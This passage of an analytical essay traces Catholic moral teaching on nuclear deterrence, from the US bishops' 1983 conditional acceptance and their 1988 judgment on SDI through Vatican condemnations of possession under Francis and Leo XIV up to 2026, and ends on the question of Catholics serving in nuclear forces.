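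The bishops kept their conditional acceptance of deterrence. Stars and Stripes' *Bishops' nuclear policy report stops short of calling for disarmament* (1988) reported that they considered deterrence morally flawed but acceptable if the government tied it to arms control and disarmament. Jerome Hanus, the bishop of St Cloud, said the bishops couldn't claim there had been "enough" progress but certainly couldn't claim there had been none. Bernardin said the report should not be their last word on the subject.

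The bishops were more divided than the unanimous vote reported by Crisis Magazine suggests. Gumbleton estimated that 50 to 60 of the 280 bishops at the meeting shared his view that deterrence was immoral, and he and others planned to issue a supplementary statement of their own. Bishops who thought the report too weak could still vote for it because it opposed new weapons and left the question open.

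The timing helped the majority. Gary Bullert, a political scientist who criticised the report in a Heritage Foundation lecture, recalled that many people had expected the bishops to repudiate deterrence completely. In *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, Bullert (1989) said they were dissuaded by the new openness in Moscow and by the INF Treaty, under which the superpowers were scrapping their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty also covered the Pershing II, which removed one of the examples the six bishops had given.

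The committee found a clear shortfall in command and control, the subject of the one 1983 recommendation that the United States could fully carry out alone. In paragraph 78 of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988* (1988), the committee welcomed improvements that would make commanders less dependent on launching missiles at the first warning of an attack, but said these were "hardly keeping up" with the growth of the weapons. It also warned that better communications could be dangerous if they encouraged leaders to believe they could survive a long nuclear exchange.

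### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The committee's most detailed judgment was on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the 1983 letter had not covered. Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983, about six weeks before the bishops voted in Chicago. It funded research into ways of destroying ballistic missiles at four stages: while their engines burned, while they released their warheads, while the warheads crossed space, and as the warheads fell toward their targets.

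Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) said that it was morally better than deterrence. Christianity Today's *Christians Take Sides on Proposed Defense System* reported that a coalition representing 35 conservative religious leaders and organisations called the existing policy "ultimately immoral" because each superpower held the other's citizens hostage. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *SDI Makes Moral Sense, Too* argued that strategic defence conformed to the just-war tradition. The bishops could not easily dismiss this case, because they had condemned any intention to kill civilians and said that deterrence could not last, and the president was now proposing to protect civilians by shooting down missiles.

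The committee agreed that some of SDI's official aims matched "key themes" of the 1983 letter, but it found that officials were describing two different programmes. Reagan spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which would require a nearly perfect defence of whole populations. Other officials wanted a partial defence that would strengthen deterrence by making Soviet planners less sure of destroying American missiles in their silos, and would leave the threat of retaliation in place. In 1986 Defence Secretary Weinberger gave three reasons for the research. Two were precautions, against a Soviet breakthrough in missile defence and against a Soviet decision to abandon the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. The third was the hope of doing without deterrence.

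In paragraphs 98 to 100 the committee refused to judge SDI by its aims alone. It said that everyone wanted to escape the threat of mutual destruction and that the dispute was about means and consequences. It therefore examined whether the defences could work, how they would affect stability and arms control, and what they would cost.

Both sides of the debate judged feasibility by criteria that the arms negotiator Paul Nitze had set out in February 1985. A defence had to work, survive a direct attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it had to cost less than the extra missiles or decoys needed to overcome the addition. Otherwise the Soviet Union could always cancel out the defence by spending less than the United States had.

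Keyworth told the committee that these problems were close to being solved. He described a battery of perhaps a dozen weapons so powerful that the Soviet Union could not hope to overwhelm it by building more missiles. But an American Physical Society study group on lasers and other beam weapons had found that most of the crucial parts needed to improve by "several orders of magnitude", meaning factors of hundreds or thousands. Even in the best case, it expected ten or more years of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such a system would work. The committee concluded that substantially more scientists doubted the system than advocated it.

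The committee's most important argument about stability was that a mediocre defence might be worse than none. A defence that could stop 500 warheads would make little difference against a first strike of 5,000. But if its owner struck first and left the enemy with 600, the defence would stop all but 100 of the warheads fired in reply. A leader with such a defence would have more to gain by attacking first, and an opponent who knew this would have more reason to fire early. The danger would be greatest while defences were only partly built, a period that Nitze himself called "tricky". The committee applied a principle that the Holy See had given the United Nations in 1976, that any move beyond deterrence should not leave the world in more danger than before.

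The evidence on arms control was more favourable to SDI than the committee's conclusion was. The Aspen Strategy Group, a panel of policy experts, argued in a report that the programme had probably prompted Soviet leaders to offer larger cuts than American negotiators had won in the 1970s and early 1980s. But the group wanted the United States to trade limits on defences for cuts in the most threatening Soviet missiles, which would work only if the government was willing to give up part of the programme. The committee saw an aggressive push toward deployment as an obstacle to agreement, which is consistent with the Aspen group's advice.

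The committee noted that Congress had raised SDI's budget by 41 percent in 1985, 97 percent in 1986 and 16 percent in 1987, to $3.2 billion. The 1987 figure was well below the $4.8 billion the administration had requested, but it made SDI the largest research programme in the Defence Department. The committee applied a rule it named after Bernardin and O'Connor, under which a programme without clear support on technical and strategic grounds should not take money while other human needs go unmet. Malone had made a similar argument about the MX in March 1985, when he told Congress that it was a "system of dubious value" and that its cost had to be weighed against famine in Ethiopia and poverty in Central America.

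In paragraph 104 the committee found that SDI offered "serious risks and very hypothetical benefits at this time". It said the programme must not erode arms control, set off a new competition in offensive weapons, weaken the stability of deterrence, or help push defence spending to a "morally disproportionate" share of the federal budget. For the immediate future, this meant research could continue within the ABM Treaty, but the government should not press for deployment. The committee called this a prudential judgment.

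### Objections to the verdict on SDI

The sharpest complaint was that the bishops had adopted consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. An early draft gave critics good reason to say so. According to Crisis Magazine, it contained the sentence "An ethic of intention must be judged by an ethic of consequences", which alarmed bishops who were opposing consequentialist arguments about abortion. The committee dropped the sentence but still called SDI "morally deficient". At Collegeville, Bishop Stanislaus Brzana asked whether that meant SDI was a sin. Bernardin hesitated for several minutes and said it was not. The next morning O'Connor proposed saying instead that plans to press for deployment did "not measure up to the moral criteria" in the report, and Bernardin accepted the change.

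The charge is not true of the final text. Catholic teaching forbids some acts whatever their results, but it has never held that a good aim is enough to justify an act. Proportionality requires people to weigh foreseeable harm, and the bishops had already applied it this way in 1983 against the government's assurances about targeting.

A better objection, from Crisis Magazine, was that if SDI was acceptable in itself and only circumstances made deployment unwise, the bishops should have asked governments to change those circumstances. The committee could, for instance, have described the kind of agreement with the Soviet Union that would make it safe to introduce defences gradually. It reported Nitze's three-stage plan for doing this, which started with deep cuts in offensive weapons, but did not develop a plan of its own.

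Bullert attacked the choice of experts. General James Abrahamson, who ran the SDI programme, had written to Bernardin to complain that the committee never sought technical information from his office. Bernardin replied sharply, with copies to all the bishops, that administration officials had briefed the committee for "most of one day". Bullert asked how that could be enough for a matter the bishops considered so grave. The briefing does seem thin, especially since the physicists' study covered only beam weapons and not interceptors that destroy a warhead by hitting it. But Bullert was wrong to say that the bishops left out the argument that even a limited defence would complicate a Soviet first strike. The committee gives that argument in paragraph 83.

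He was more persuasive about money. He calculated that even if the first stage of deployment cost $15 billion a year, it would take only a little more than one percent of the federal budget, and the bishops never said what share would be disproportionate. He also pointed out that under the Bernardin-O'Connor rule, controversy alone could stop a programme. Experts disagreed just as deeply about the existing deterrent, which cost far more, but the bishops did not apply the rule to it.

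Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, wanted the whole section rewritten. He called the physicists' report "obviously politicized" and asked why Soviet leaders were so anxious to stop SDI if it could not work. The chair ruled his speech out of order because it was a comment rather than a question. Soviet opposition was weaker evidence that SDI could work than Ryan thought. A government might fear even a partial defence, because it would work best against the few of its missiles that survived a surprise attack.

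The critics disagreed about how much the bishops had forbidden. Bullert cited the defence analyst Frank Gaffney, who believed that keeping research within the ABM Treaty would end the programme. Crisis Magazine thought the bishops had endorsed research and seemed to accept cautious movement toward deployment. The words "at this time" and "in the immediate future" support the magazine's reading, because they let the committee reconsider if the evidence improved. But the committee allowed no exception to the treaty, which ruled out most of what the programme's supporters wanted to build.

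### The 1993 statement

The Soviet Union collapsed before the bishops reviewed their letter again. In 1990 a writer in Crisis Magazine had already argued that events were proving them wrong. He reasoned that arms reductions could not have made war less likely, because the danger had receded while the deterrent was still in place. He credited Western firmness, new missiles in Europe and SDI, and thought the policies the bishops recommended would not have produced the same result. He was right that political change came before the deepest cuts. It is much harder to show that SDI caused the change, and his own account also attributes it partly to the failing Soviet economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions.

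The bishops approved *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* on 17 November 1993 to mark the tenth anniversary of their 1983 pastoral letter. A subcommittee of their Committee on International Policy had drafted it. They presented it as a reflection, not a new pastoral letter, and said they did not mean to revisit "the choices of the past". Much of the document deals with regional wars, humanitarian intervention and the arms trade.

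In the nuclear section, also available as *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems* (1993), the bishops restated the three tests in one sentence without changing their substance. They then reported two views on whether the 1983 judgment still held.

Some people thought it did, because governments had made significant progress in reducing nuclear weapons, including the most destabilising ones, and still needed some of the remaining weapons against existing nuclear threats. Others wanted the bishops to abandon their acceptance of deterrence. They argued that the Soviet threat had gone, yet the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to accept that they had to eliminate their weapons. They also asked on what moral basis the United States could tell other countries to do without nuclear weapons while calling its own deterrent necessary.

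The bishops wrote that the 1983 judgment "remains a useful guide" to the moral status of nuclear weapons, because it recognised the dilemmas these still posed and reflected the progress made toward meeting the conditions. They kept the conditions but did not say plainly whether the United States had met them.

They did, however, make the conditions stricter. In 1983 they had called for deep cuts without saying where reductions should end. In 1993 they wrote that eliminating nuclear weapons was more than a moral ideal and "should be a policy goal". A group of U.S. Catholic bishops relied on this sentence in 1998 when they argued that the conditions had not been met. The 1993 statement also called for a "minimal" deterrent and for cuts well beyond the START treaties, which would leave more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in the world. It allowed the nuclear powers to keep their deterrents, "only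 temporarily", if they used their power to help build a more just and stable international order. The 1983 conditions had not required this.

The bishops had also become more willing to have the United States act first. They now advocated "disarmament by example", in which the United States would take careful but clear steps to end its dependence on weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the independent initiatives they had proposed in 1983, these steps did not depend on a response.

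### What could have ended the acceptance

The bishops never set a level of failure at which they would withdraw their acceptance. Krol's 1979 warning had come closer to setting one. Bullert, who disagreed with the bishops about almost everything, noted that in 1983 they had announced no acceptable rate for dismantling the deterrent, and he found none in the 1988 text either.

The 1993 statement comes closest to setting a trigger. The bishops wrote that an active American commitment to disarmament and collective security was "the only moral basis" for temporarily keeping the deterrent, so without that commitment it would have no moral basis. But they did not say how to recognise an active commitment, or what the government would have to do if it lacked one. A president could cite continuing talks as evidence of commitment even if the talks had produced nothing for years.

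The bishops' verdict also stayed the same under very different conditions. They accepted deterrence in 1983, when they thought arms control had achieved far too little. They still accepted it in 1988, after one treaty and several years of new weapons, and in 1993, when the superpower rivalry that had led them to accept it was over. It is hard to name plausible facts, short of a complete end to negotiations, that would have changed their answer.

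The bishops could have cited one clear failure. Their first test allowed deterrence only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, but the United States had never promised not to use them first. In 1993 the bishops were still asking it to make that promise and to reject nuclear threats against non-nuclear dangers. They had earlier given NATO time because of Soviet conventional forces, which were no longer a reason for delay. Even so, they treated the missing promise as work still to be done rather than as a broken condition.

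The bishops were much firmer about SDI, partly because a refusal had a clear practical result. If the government failed to show that missile defence was safe, it would not deploy the system. The committee could put the burden of proof on the programme's supporters without changing anything already in place. With the deterrent, the burden lay on those who wanted to end the acceptance, and they could not confidently predict what would happen if it ended.

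The committee refused to judge SDI by its aims, and the same reasoning should have counted against the deterrent. If a government cannot justify missile defences by saying that they will one day make nuclear weapons obsolete, it cannot justify its nuclear missiles as a step toward disarmament either. The bishops would have to judge both policies by what they were likely to achieve. This would have settled whether the third test concerned effort or results, which the bishops had left unclear in 1983, but the demand for an "active commitment" in 1993 made it unclear again.

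A defender of the reviews could say that they were never meant to trigger an automatic withdrawal of the bishops' acceptance. Hehir (1989), in *There's No Deterring the Catholic Bishops*, credited the bishops' exchange with the government with promoting moral debate about deterrence and bringing the ethics of consequences into it. Condemning the deterrent outright might have made it harder for the bishops to influence decisions about particular weapons, as they tried to do with the MX and SDI. But officials had little reason to worry about losing the bishops' acceptance, because the bishops had never told them what would end it.

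## From unmet condition to condemned possession, 1997 to 2026

In 1997, four years after the US bishops called their 1983 judgment a useful guide, the Holy See told the United Nations that nuclear weapons could not be justified. By 2019 Pope Francis had called possessing them immoral. Church authorities reached this position in stages, through texts that differed greatly in authority, and they did not always give the same reason.

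Someone who accepts something on a condition can later reject it either because the condition was not met or because the thing was always wrong. In the first case, the Church would say that it tolerated nuclear deterrents so that governments could disarm, and they did not. A government might then still regain the Church's acceptance by disarming in earnest, and the bishops made no moral error in 1983. In the second case, no condition could have made possession acceptable, so the bishops were wrong to accept it, as John Paul II had been in 1982.

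### Martino's speech and the Pax Christi evaluation

Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998) reprints passages from a speech that Archbishop Renato Martino, the Holy See's observer at the UN, gave to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 15 October 1997. Martino said that nuclear weapons "cannot be justified" and "deserve condemnation", and he wanted governments to negotiate a ban, as they had for biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. He also cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate international law. However, the court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its own survival was at stake, the case nuclear powers care about most.

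Martino accused these powers of "clinging to their outmoded rationales for nuclear deterrence". An outmoded rationale is one that used to hold, so his wording better fits the claim that a condition for accepting deterrence had failed than the claim that deterrence had always been wrong.

In June 1998, for the fifteenth anniversary of the bishops' letter, a group of American bishops who belonged to Pax Christi published their own evaluation of US policy. The press release put their number at 73. The headline on a later copy gives 75, but both copies list 73 names. The signers included Gumbleton, Hunthausen and Matthiesen, as well as John Roach, the conference's president in 1983, and Joseph Fiorenza, who became its president in November 1998. Twenty-five of the signers had retired and 48 were still in office. For comparison, about 280 bishops had attended the 1988 meeting at Collegeville.

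The signers did not speak for the conference, which never adopted their text. Readers can easily miss this because the signers use "we" for both themselves and the whole conference in 1983.

They judged American policy by three criteria, which they presented as those of 1983. But their list differs from the one in paragraph 188.

| The 1983 letter | The 1998 criteria | The signers' finding |
|---|---|---|
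| Deterrence only prevents nuclear use by others (188) | Kept | Not met: the United States also wanted to deter chemical and biological attacks and protect "vital national interests" |
| Sufficiency, without superiority (188) | Left out | None |
| A step toward progressive disarmament (188) | Kept, with elimination as the goal | Not met: the United States meant to keep its deterrent indefinitely |
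| Not adequate as a long-term basis for peace (186) | Made a criterion: an interim policy only | Not met: deterrence was "being institutionalized" |

By leaving out sufficiency, the signers dropped the test on which the government had made the most progress. They admitted that the United States and the former Soviet republics had eliminated some of their "huge, superfluous stockpiles", which is roughly a move toward sufficiency. The criterion they added overlaps with the disarmament test, since a policy that nobody plans to end is not a step toward disarmament. Their three findings were therefore closer to two independent ones. The demand for elimination came from the conference's 1993 statement. Large cuts, which a government could cite as progress under the 1983 wording, counted for little under the 1993 wording unless the government meant to reach zero.

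The signers' main evidence for permanence was the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which they expected to cost $60 billion over twelve years. They also cited a timetable under which the United States would rely on its deterrent until 2065. A scientist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory gave that date to a visiting Pax Christi delegation, so it is weak evidence of national policy. The programme's scientists would use computer simulations to maintain warheads without exploding any, and the bishops themselves had recommended a ban on nuclear tests in 1983. The programme is therefore ambiguous evidence, because a government would need one like it whether it wanted to keep its weapons for decades or to stop testing while it negotiated.

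The signers had a stronger case about the purpose of deterrence. A 1997 presidential directive allowed for nuclear weapons to deter chemical and biological attacks, which plainly goes beyond preventing nuclear use. But The Washington Post, in the report they cite, also said that officials had dropped the aim of prevailing in a long nuclear war. Paragraph 188 had called planning for this unacceptable. By this test, American policy had improved in one respect and worsened in another, but the signers mentioned only the second change.

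India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons that May. In the press release, Pax Christi USA quotes Gumbleton as saying that either all nations must give up the right to these weapons or all nations will claim it. The signers also thought deterrence had become more likely to fail, because a single "rogue state" might call the bluff.

The signers formally concluded that the legitimacy of the deterrent "is now lacking", meaning that the condition had failed. But they also wrote that nuclear weapons must never be used, whatever the provocation, and that deterrence "has always included the intention to use the weapons" if it failed. If it is also wrong to intend a wrongful act, as the bishops held in 1983, then deterrence was already wrong in 1983. The signers did not draw this harsher conclusion. They also made the earlier letter stricter than it was by citing paragraph 150 for a ban on all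 nuclear use, although the bishops reject only starting a nuclear war there.

### The Holy See in 2005 and 2006

Archbishop Celestino Migliore, Martino's successor at the UN, stated most clearly that the condition had failed. In May 2005 he told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the Holy See had given deterrence a "limited acceptance" during the Cold War, on the clear condition that it be a step toward disarmament. He said the Holy See had "never countenanced nuclear deterrence as a permanent measure" and still did not. Deterrence, he said, was now driving the development of new weapons and so preventing real disarmament.

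The Church had accepted deterrence as a way toward disarmament, but if Migliore was right, it had become an obstacle. Paul VI had feared something like this in 1978, when he warned that a balance of power pushes each side to seek a margin of superiority. But Migliore did not call possession immoral, and strictly speaking he rejected only permanent deterrence, which John Paul II had never accepted either.

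Benedict XVI took a different position in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2006. He called the view of governments that count on nuclear arms for their security "not only baneful but also completely fallacious", because a nuclear war would have only victims. He asked the countries that had nuclear weapons, and those that wanted them, to agree on progressive disarmament. *Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2015 collection from the Caritas in Veritate Foundation in Geneva, reprints the message.

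Benedict disputed the supposed benefit of deterrence. The American bishops had accepted deterrence mainly because people credited it with preventing nuclear war, so if it gave no security, they would have lost their main reason for accepting it. His argument is hard to confine to 2006, because if nuclear weapons could not make a country safe then, they presumably could not in 1983, when there were many more of them. Still, Benedict did not say that his predecessor had been wrong, and he too asked for gradual, mutual disarmament.

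### *Time for Abolition* and Reichberg's argument

The Holy See first called possession of nuclear weapons immoral in December 2014, in *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, which its diplomats submitted to a conference in Vienna on the weapons' humanitarian impact. More than 140 countries attended, and according to Catholic News Agency's *At Vienna conference, Holy See renews call for nuclear disarmament*, it was the first conference in the series to draw any of the five recognised nuclear powers. Pope Francis did not sign the document, though he sent the conference a message of his own.

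The diplomats called possession of nuclear weapons "morally problematic", even for deterrence. Later they said it was time to affirm "the immorality of their possession". They explained the break with earlier teaching by saying that circumstances had changed, since the Church had accepted possession provisionally, on a condition that governments had not met.

In another passage, however, they questioned the distinction between possession and use on which the old acceptance depended. They argued that the intention to use nuclear weapons is present before a president decides to fire them, because people have already prepared them for use by drawing up target plans, holding drills, keeping forces on alert and screening the operators for conscientious objectors. Quinlan and Novak had made much the same observation in the 1980s to defend deterrence. The observation was as true in 1983 as in 2014,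 so it supports the view that possession was wrong all along.

Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, defended the document in the main chapter of *Nuclear Deterrence*. He discussed nuclear use first because he wanted to show that nobody can judge deterrence separately from it.

The American bishops had relied on discrimination and proportionality. Reichberg added a rule that protects soldiers. Since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments have recognised a ban on weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering, as poison gas does. Reichberg argued that radiation does the same, because it kills some victims slowly, leaves others with lasting illness, and may harm their children. By this argument, even firing a small warhead at troops in open country would be wrong. He compared it to torture, which no military advantage can excuse.

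A few imaginable strikes would hurt almost nobody, such as one on an underground bunker or one that blocked a mountain pass with a landslide. He argued against these too, citing the contamination they would spread, the risk of escalation, and the danger of breaking a seventy-year habit of not using nuclear weapons.

Reichberg then moved from the use of nuclear weapons to the threat of using them. For a deterrent to be credible, a government has to convey that it would really retaliate. Kavka had argued that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though carrying it out would be wrong. Reichberg answered him with the work of David Gauthier, a philosopher who had defended nuclear deterrence. Gauthier reasoned that anyone deciding whether to adopt a deterrent intention must consider how bad it would be to carry it out, weighted by the chance that deterrence fails. If adopting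 the intention is still rational, so is acting on it. Reichberg accepted this link but used it to argue the reverse, that because massive retaliation is never permissible, neither is the intention to carry it out. Gauthier himself retreated ten years after his defense of deterrence and wrote that a rational agent cannot sincerely issue an "apocalyptic threat".

Paul Ramsey's defence of deterrence was harder to answer. Ramsey thought a government could aim only at military forces, and the enemy's fear of unintended civilian deaths nearby would help to deter an attack. Reichberg accepted that double effect might have justified Quinlan's example, in which NATO stops a full Soviet invasion with battlefield nuclear weapons and kills many civilians as a side effect. But double effect applies only if the strike itself is permissible, and he had already argued that nuclear strikes on soldiers almost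 never are.

The case against Ramsey therefore depends heavily on the claim about needless suffering, which is the weakest part of the chapter. The rule forbids suffering that adds nothing to the military result, and a general might reply that no other weapon would stop an armoured invasion in time. Reichberg wrote only that small nuclear weapons "arguably" belong with chemical and biological ones. He also cited the lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen, who thought lawful uses highly improbable but found it "unpersuasive" to call every nuclear weapon inherently indiscriminate or disproportionate. If some strikes on troops are permissible, Ramsey's argument works again, but only for an arsenal built for such strikes.

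This reasoning would also have applied in 1983, when threats already needed credibility and radiation already harmed soldiers. Reichberg reported the diplomats' explanation that circumstances had changed, and he thought it natural because governments had made so little progress. But in his conclusion he credited "our better understanding today that nuclear deterrence lacks a proper moral foundation", which implies that the earlier view was mistaken even when it was adopted. A change of circumstances would not imply that.

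Unlike Grisez, who wanted the United States to disarm at once, Reichberg rejected unilateral disarmament. He wrote that it would "invite nuclear blackmail", which no responsible government could accept, so countries had to give up the weapons together. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because if the threat is immoral, a government has no right to keep making it while it waits for others to disarm.

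The collection's editors also mixed the two grounds. They wrote that the nuclear powers had never treated deterrence as temporary, which concerns the condition. They then gave reasons why deterrence is "not morally sustainable". Two of these, that any military use would cause wide civilian casualties and that deterrence keeps the world in a "frozen state of total war", could already have been given in 1983.

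### Francis condemns possession

In July 2017 the Holy See was one of 122 states that voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to ICAN, the main campaign for the treaty. The treaty bars its members from possessing nuclear weapons or threatening to use them. The Holy See has no nuclear weapons, but by joining the treaty it committed itself to the view that governments should outlaw possessing them.

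Francis made the moral judgment himself on 10 November 2017, in a speech to a disarmament symposium at the Vatican. He said that, given the catastrophic humanitarian and environmental effects of any nuclear use and the risk of an accidental explosion, the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He added that the weapons serve a mentality of fear.

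Francis based this condemnation mainly on risk, not on the failure to disarm or on Grisez's argument that possession includes an intention to kill the innocent. Risk can support either account of what had changed. Accidents could have happened at any time since 1945, which suggests that possession was always wrong. But it may be reasonable to run a serious risk for a short time to escape a worse one, and still wrong to run it for seventy years. On that view, John Paul II could have been right to accept deterrence conditionally in 1982, and Francis could have been right to condemn possession in 2017.

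At Hiroshima on 24 November 2019, Francis called the use of atomic energy for war immoral, "just as the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral". He attached no condition to this judgment and did not say when possession had become immoral. On the flight home he told reporters that this should go into the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, and again mentioned accidents and the madness of a single leader. The Catechism at that time expressed only "strong moral reservations" about deterrence through the accumulation of arms.

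The form of these statements affects how far they bind Catholics. A speech to a symposium, an address at a memorial and an answer on an aeroplane all rank below an encyclical. In the encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, published a year after his Hiroshima address, Francis doubted that a stability based on fear could last and called the total elimination of nuclear weapons "a moral and humanitarian imperative". He did not repeat there that possession is immoral. In 2022 he sent a message to the first meeting of the Prohibition Treaty's members, praising the treaty's "courageous vision". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that at the second meeting, in 2023, the Holy See asked for a "moral revolution" to replace security based on the "precarious balance of deterrence".

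### What Catholic defenders of deterrence can reply

Quinlan, probably the ablest Catholic defender of deterrence, died in 2009, before the Holy See condemned possession. His charge that the American bishops were incoherent does not apply to Francis, who rejected both use and possession. Quinlan thought rejecting both was mistaken, because he believed some nuclear use could be justified.

A Catholic who follows Quinlan can therefore say that Francis's conclusion holds only if every nuclear use is wrong, and that nobody has quite shown this. Reichberg's hedges support this argument. But McCormick's old objection that a few legitimate strikes cannot justify thousands of other weapons still applies.

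Another reply is that Francis, who relied partly on the danger of accidents, overestimated it. The size of that risk depends on warning systems, locks on warheads and the training of crews. In 1983 the bishops treated such matters as prudential and recommended stronger command and control, not abolition on that ground. A Catholic officer who knows the safety record might think the pope misjudged the risk, much as a Catholic in 1983 could reject the bishops' forecast about escalation. This is a fair reply to the 2017 speech, but it is weaker against Francis's words at Hiroshima, where he stated a moral judgment that did not depend on the size of any risk.

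Defenders can also argue that countries might rearm after abolition. Reichberg cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that people would still know how to make nuclear weapons. In a serious crisis, several countries might race to rebuild them, and the first to finish would have a reason to strike before the others caught up. The Church has always answered that countries must disarm together under inspection, which makes a secret race harder but does not remove the knowledge.

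This objection applies mostly to disarming too quickly, and the Prohibition Treaty partly accounts for it. A nuclear power that joins must immediately take its weapons off operational status, which ends its threat to use them, but it can take years to destroy them under a plan that other members can check. The treaty thus avoids the difficulty Reichberg leaves his readers with, but only for a government willing to give up its threat before its rivals do.

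### The American bishops after Francis

The US bishops' conference did not follow Francis with an equally strong judgment. In July 2020, before the 75th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, it renewed its "urgent call to make progress" on nuclear disarmament, which was close to what it had been asking for since 1983. By the letter's fortieth anniversary in 2023, the conference had not voted to withdraw its conditional acceptance, and the 1993 statement was still its last full treatment of the subject.

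The conference could hardly defend that acceptance against the pope, since it had based it on an earlier pope's sentence in 1983. But the text it adopted then still stood after the papal position changed, so the American bishops' collective teaching still accepted deterrence conditionally while the pope rejected it.

John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe, tried to close this gap. His New Mexico archdiocese includes the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories and an air force base that stores many warheads. In his January 2022 pastoral letter, *Living in the Light of Christ's Peace*, he wrote that Francis had moved the Church from conditional acceptance of deterrence to "the moral imperative of abolition". He thought his archdiocese had a particular duty to support the Prohibition Treaty because people there had built the first bombs. He also argued that the United States kept far more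 weapons than it needed to deter an attack, applying the sufficiency test that the Pax Christi bishops had left out.

A bishop can teach only in his own diocese, but in 2023 Wester and Paul Etienne, the archbishop of Seattle, formed a partnership with the dioceses of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to work to abolish nuclear weapons. Etienne holds Hunthausen's old post, and the Pacific base for American missile submarines is across the water from Seattle.

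### Leo XIV and the Prohibition Treaty's first review

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has attacked deterrence mainly as a way of thinking about security. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, he wrote that nuclear deterrence rests on fear and domination instead of law, justice and trust. On 1 May, at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, the Holy See (2026) quoted another part of the message, in which Leo describes a "confrontational logic" that goes far beyond legitimate defence and in which people come to see being unprepared for war as a fault. Its delegation asked for a renewed commitment to disarmament "rather than perpetuating deterrence" and urged all countries to join the Prohibition Treaty.

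Leo returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on AI. OSV News' *Pope Leo* (2026) reports that he criticised governments for dismantling agreements to reduce nuclear weapons and for treating nuclear deterrence as "indispensable" to their security. An encyclical carries more authority than the speeches in which Francis condemned possession.

In the same chapter Leo called just-war theory "outdated", though he kept the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The American bishops had drawn their whole judgment from that theory, but his criticism probably doesn't undermine all of their 1983 letter. He objected that governments had used the theory to justify any kind of war, and he still insisted that those who choose targets must not confuse combatants with civilians, so the main restraints of 1983 survive. The permission for deterrence becomes harder to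 defend, because a defender would now have to show that threatening a nuclear strike counts as self-defence in the strictest sense.

In October 2026 Archbishop Christophe El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer at the UN, rejected the most common argument for keeping nuclear weapons. He said that a worse security environment "cannot justify deeper reliance on nuclear weapons" and makes eliminating them more urgent, as Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* reports. He also said that measures to reduce nuclear risks "cannot substitute for disarmament". In 1993 the US bishops had reported, as one respectable view, that existing nuclear threats still justified keeping some weapons. The Holy See no longer accepts this reasoning. Accepting it would give every nuclear power a permanent excuse to keep its weapons, since each can cite the others' arsenals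 as a threat.

The first review conference of the Prohibition Treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened it by warning that nuclear risks were rising, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). El-Kassis told the delegates that the treaty's significance "cannot be overstated". Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026) reports that he took the phrase "culture of power" from Leo's encyclical and applied it to countries that seek security by threatening catastrophe.

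He also gave a new reason for rejecting deterrence. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* quotes his warning that armed forces are bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications. He thought the "speed, opacity and unpredictability" of these systems could cause miscalculation and leave people less time to decide. Deterrence assumes that each side calculates rationally and can predict the other, and he argued that AI casts doubt on both assumptions. This extends the bishops' 1983 warning about hair-trigger launches. Because his argument depends on recent technology, it fits the view that deterrence has become less acceptable over time, but it doesn't show that deterrence was wrong in 1983.

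The treaty's members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Catholic Culture's *Catholic organizations, religious orders sign interfaith appeal against nuclear weapons* reports that more than two dozen Catholic orders and organisations signed the appeal during the meeting. No nuclear power has joined the treaty, so none of the governments whose weapons the Holy See condemns had to account for them at the meeting.

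### Catholics in the nuclear forces

Francis told governments that possession was immoral, but he did not say what this meant for the Catholics who work with the weapons, including missile launch officers, submarine crews, and the engineers who design and maintain warheads.

In their 1983 letter, the bishops said that nobody may carry out an order deliberately aimed at killing civilians. They did not ask anyone to leave the armed forces, and they told workers in the weapons industry that the Catholic community should support those who left for reasons of conscience and help those who stayed to keep evaluating their work. This advice was reasonable while the bishops accepted the deterrent, because a person may help with something acceptable. It is less clear how much of it still applies once possession is immoral.

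Catholic moralists usually approach such questions by asking how a person cooperates in someone else's wrong. Formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongful intention, is never permissible. Material cooperation, which means helping without sharing that intention, can be permissible for a serious enough reason. The closer the help is to the wrongful act, the more serious the reason must be. A cook on a missile submarine cooperates less closely than the officer who holds a launch key, and a taxpayer less closely than either.

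The two accounts of why the Church changed its judgment have different implications for these people. If possession became wrong because governments failed to disarm, the fault lies chiefly with political leaders, who could negotiate and do not. A launch officer might then stay for a good reason, such as keeping the weapons safe until someone dismantles them, provided he is resolved never to fire unjustly.

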